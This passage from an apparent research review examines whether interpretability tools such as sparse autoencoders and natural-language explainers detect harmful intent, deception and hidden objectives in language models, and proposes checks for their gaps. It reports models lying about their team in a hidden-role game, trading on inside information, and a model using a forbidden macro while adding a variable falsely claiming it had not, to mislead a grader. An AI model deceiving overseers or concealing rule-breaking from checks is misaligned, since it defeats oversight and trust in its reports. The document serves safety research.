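Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and suspect that more than one is right. The dictionary may lack directions that matter for harmful intent, or it may have learned the relevant concepts without separating them cleanly. It may also represent misleading cues as well as the real ones, in which case nothing would make a sparse classifier favor the real ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would not provide a short description of it.

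Marks objects that such experiments don't test whether a dictionary is complete. He argues that even a complete dictionary might not produce sparse classifiers that generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that he would have been happy with a slightly worse result, but that a large gap suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concepts. I think Marks is right about the classifiers that use a few units. But his objection doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which lost accuracy even though it could use every direction that the dictionary rebuilt.

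### The same test on harmless concepts

A loss on harmful intent supports the claim that safety-relevant computation regularly falls outside the vocabulary only if harmless concepts fare better. The closest thing to a comparison is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, most of them unrelated to safety, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether an athlete plays basketball. Its main results come from the same size of Gemma 2 model, and the same layer, as the harmful-intent study.

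For each task, they found the units whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. To test whether these classifiers would help someone who already had five standard methods, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and measured its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers to the five standard methods slightly lowered the average test score.

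The team had expected SAEs to do better when learning was hard. They tested this with as few as two training examples, with one answer as rare as 5%, and with up to half of the training labels flipped. On average, SAEs brought no improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance in language, SAE classifiers often generalised worse than an ordinary probe.

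The pattern from the harmful-intent study also appears with harmless concepts. If anything, this counts against the idea that dictionaries are especially likely to miss dangerous concepts. But it doesn't properly test whether m_s > m_c, because the two studies used different data and classifiers, and the study of harmless concepts didn't measure how much information the reconstruction lost.

### Units labelled "deception"

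An auditor might look for a unit labelled "deception" and check whether it fires. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden teams. The model reads an invented record of the earlier rounds and learns that it is its team's secret leader and that the team loses if it is exposed. The other players then demand to know which team it is on, and it has to answer. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

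They then checked which units in public dictionaries were active during these lies. In Gemma Scope, units labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. Of the units they expected to fire, only one, for secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

The researchers also tried to stop the lying in Llama 3.3 70B by turning more than 100 deception-related units down as far as the tool allowed, and by turning them up. The model kept claiming to be on the wrong team. The same tool worked on simpler topics. For example, turning down a unit for bananas could stop the model from mentioning them.

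The inactive units could reflect a loss at the labelling step. A unit that fires on stories and news reports about deception may well deserve the label "deception" but have nothing to do with the model's own lying. Absorption could also explain the inactivity, since a narrower unit for games with hidden roles might fire in these cases instead. Or the dictionary may have no unit for strategic lying.

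A less worrying possibility is that the model was following the role it was given and didn't represent its answer as deception, since people normally lie about their team in such games. The study doesn't include a probe showing that deception was readable from the activations, so we can't tell whether the dictionary missed anything. The samples were also small, with 2 to 30 games per model.

A second experiment suggests that unit activities can distinguish good and bad conduct even when the units' labels don't. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts that tempted them to trade on inside information. When they plotted average unit activities for a Llama 70B model, the prompts where it made the trade were largely separated from those where it refused.

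The units that differed most have labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These labels don't support the team's suggestion that the dictionary captures ethical decision-making. The units could instead reflect differences in how the prompts were worded or in what a trade looks like when written down. Finding out would require comparing trades and refusals on prompts with the same wording, and testing the result on new prompts.

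### When explanations did find the cause

Researchers have also used explanations to trace flaws to causes that nobody had named in advance. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI used a dictionary to study emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. They compared unit activities in GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning and found several units for misaligned "personas". The most influential, a "toxic persona" unit, fired in ordinary text on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in a fine-tuned one.

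This result is consistent with the failed audit. Fiction and history are full of villains, so a dictionary trained on general text can easily have a unit for how they talk. The fine-tuned model reused this common concept, while the model with the hidden objective relied on one that general text hardly contains. If this explanation is right, the chances of finding a flaw with a dictionary depend more on whether the flaw builds on a concept common in the dictionary's training text than on how dangerous the flaw is.

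NLAs have had similar successes. When Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions forbade, it also added a variable to its code stating that it had used none. The model gave no reason for adding the variable, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations described it as a way to mislead a presumed grader. NLA explanations also helped the team find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, by leading them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

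Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that such successes are compatible with the poor results on known concepts. They think SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on a concept that someone has already named, but are especially good for discovering concepts that nobody has thought of. Even Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for discovery. One of the units that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones fired on question marks, which revealed that only the harmless dataset contained questions.

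I find this distinction convincing as advice about when to use an SAE. It doesn't help much in estimating how often SAEs miss things, because researchers publish the causes they find and can't list the ones they miss.

### Checks for gaps

Auditors can measure how much an explainer misses, at least for concepts they choose themselves. Four checks seem practical.

**Planting concepts.** Researchers can teach a model a known concept and check whether the explainer reports it. Anthropic has made this easier by publishing a version of its hidden-objective model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Korznikov and colleagues' work with artificial data shows why knowing the answer helps, since the reconstruction score was good even though most of the features were missing.

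Researchers could test whether safety-relevant computation regularly falls outside the vocabulary by planting pairs of concepts in models. One model might learn from 1,000 invented documents that a certain phrase marks a safety test, and another from 1,000 similar documents that the phrase marks a cookery contest. Both would learn to change their behaviour in the same harmless-looking way when the phrase appears. If explainers missed the safety test more often than the contest across many such pairs, rarity couldn't be the reason. However, planted concepts may be easier to find than natural ones, especially when documents have already put them into words.

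**Using a probe as a reference.** For a concept with labelled examples, an auditor can measure how much survives each step:

1. Train probes on whole activations at several layers and tokens, and note the best score.
2. Note the score at the layer and token that the explainer reads.
3. Train a probe on the dictionary's unit activities there.
4. Give a reader only the labels of the active units and ask the same question.
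5. Check whether the final report gives the right answer.

Suppose the accuracies for the first four steps are 98%, 95%, 92% and 60% on a balanced yes-or-no question. The dictionary then preserves the concept well, and most of the loss comes from the labels. If accuracy had already fallen to 60% at the third step, better labels wouldn't help much.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present, which is near the weak end of Shi and colleagues' ranking of claims about features. To show that the model uses the information, an auditor has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Without this test, the auditor might blame a dictionary for dropping information the model ignores.

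An auditor can remove the reconstruction error by replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, then check the behaviour of interest, such as whether the model still refuses. An average over ordinary text isn't enough, because a rare behaviour hardly affects it. If the behaviour changes, the auditor can swap the errors of two similar prompts, as in the experiment on verb forms, to help show whether the error contains something that matters. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behaviour suppressed through a unit can return through the reconstruction error, so controlling the unit doesn't prove that the dictionary has captured the behaviour.

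**Comparing decompositions and layers.** A dictionary's settings can determine whether it has any readable safety units. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with about 20,000 units on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using text about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. They counted the units that responded specifically to one of these subjects. The dictionaries below all read the layer's MLP output and differ only in how many units are active at once.

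| Active units | Reconstruction error | Safety units found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction would mean choosing the one with no safety units. It probably loses very little information, since it rebuilds the activation almost perfectly. But a tenth of its units are active on every token, so hardly any unit can be specific to one subject, and the information no longer appears in the labels. Weng and colleagues argue that safety subjects lose their units because they make up a small part of what the model represents. They didn't count units for equally narrow harmless subjects, which may also have disappeared.

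Using several explainers helps only if they miss different concepts. If two dictionaries each miss 40% of concepts, together they miss only 16% when their misses are independent, but still 40% when they miss the same ones. Dictionaries of different widths tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly, so a wider version of the same dictionary is a poor check on the original. A dictionary trained on different text, an NLA at an earlier layer or a set of probes is more likely to have different gaps. Testing each explainer on planted concepts can show how much their gaps overlap.
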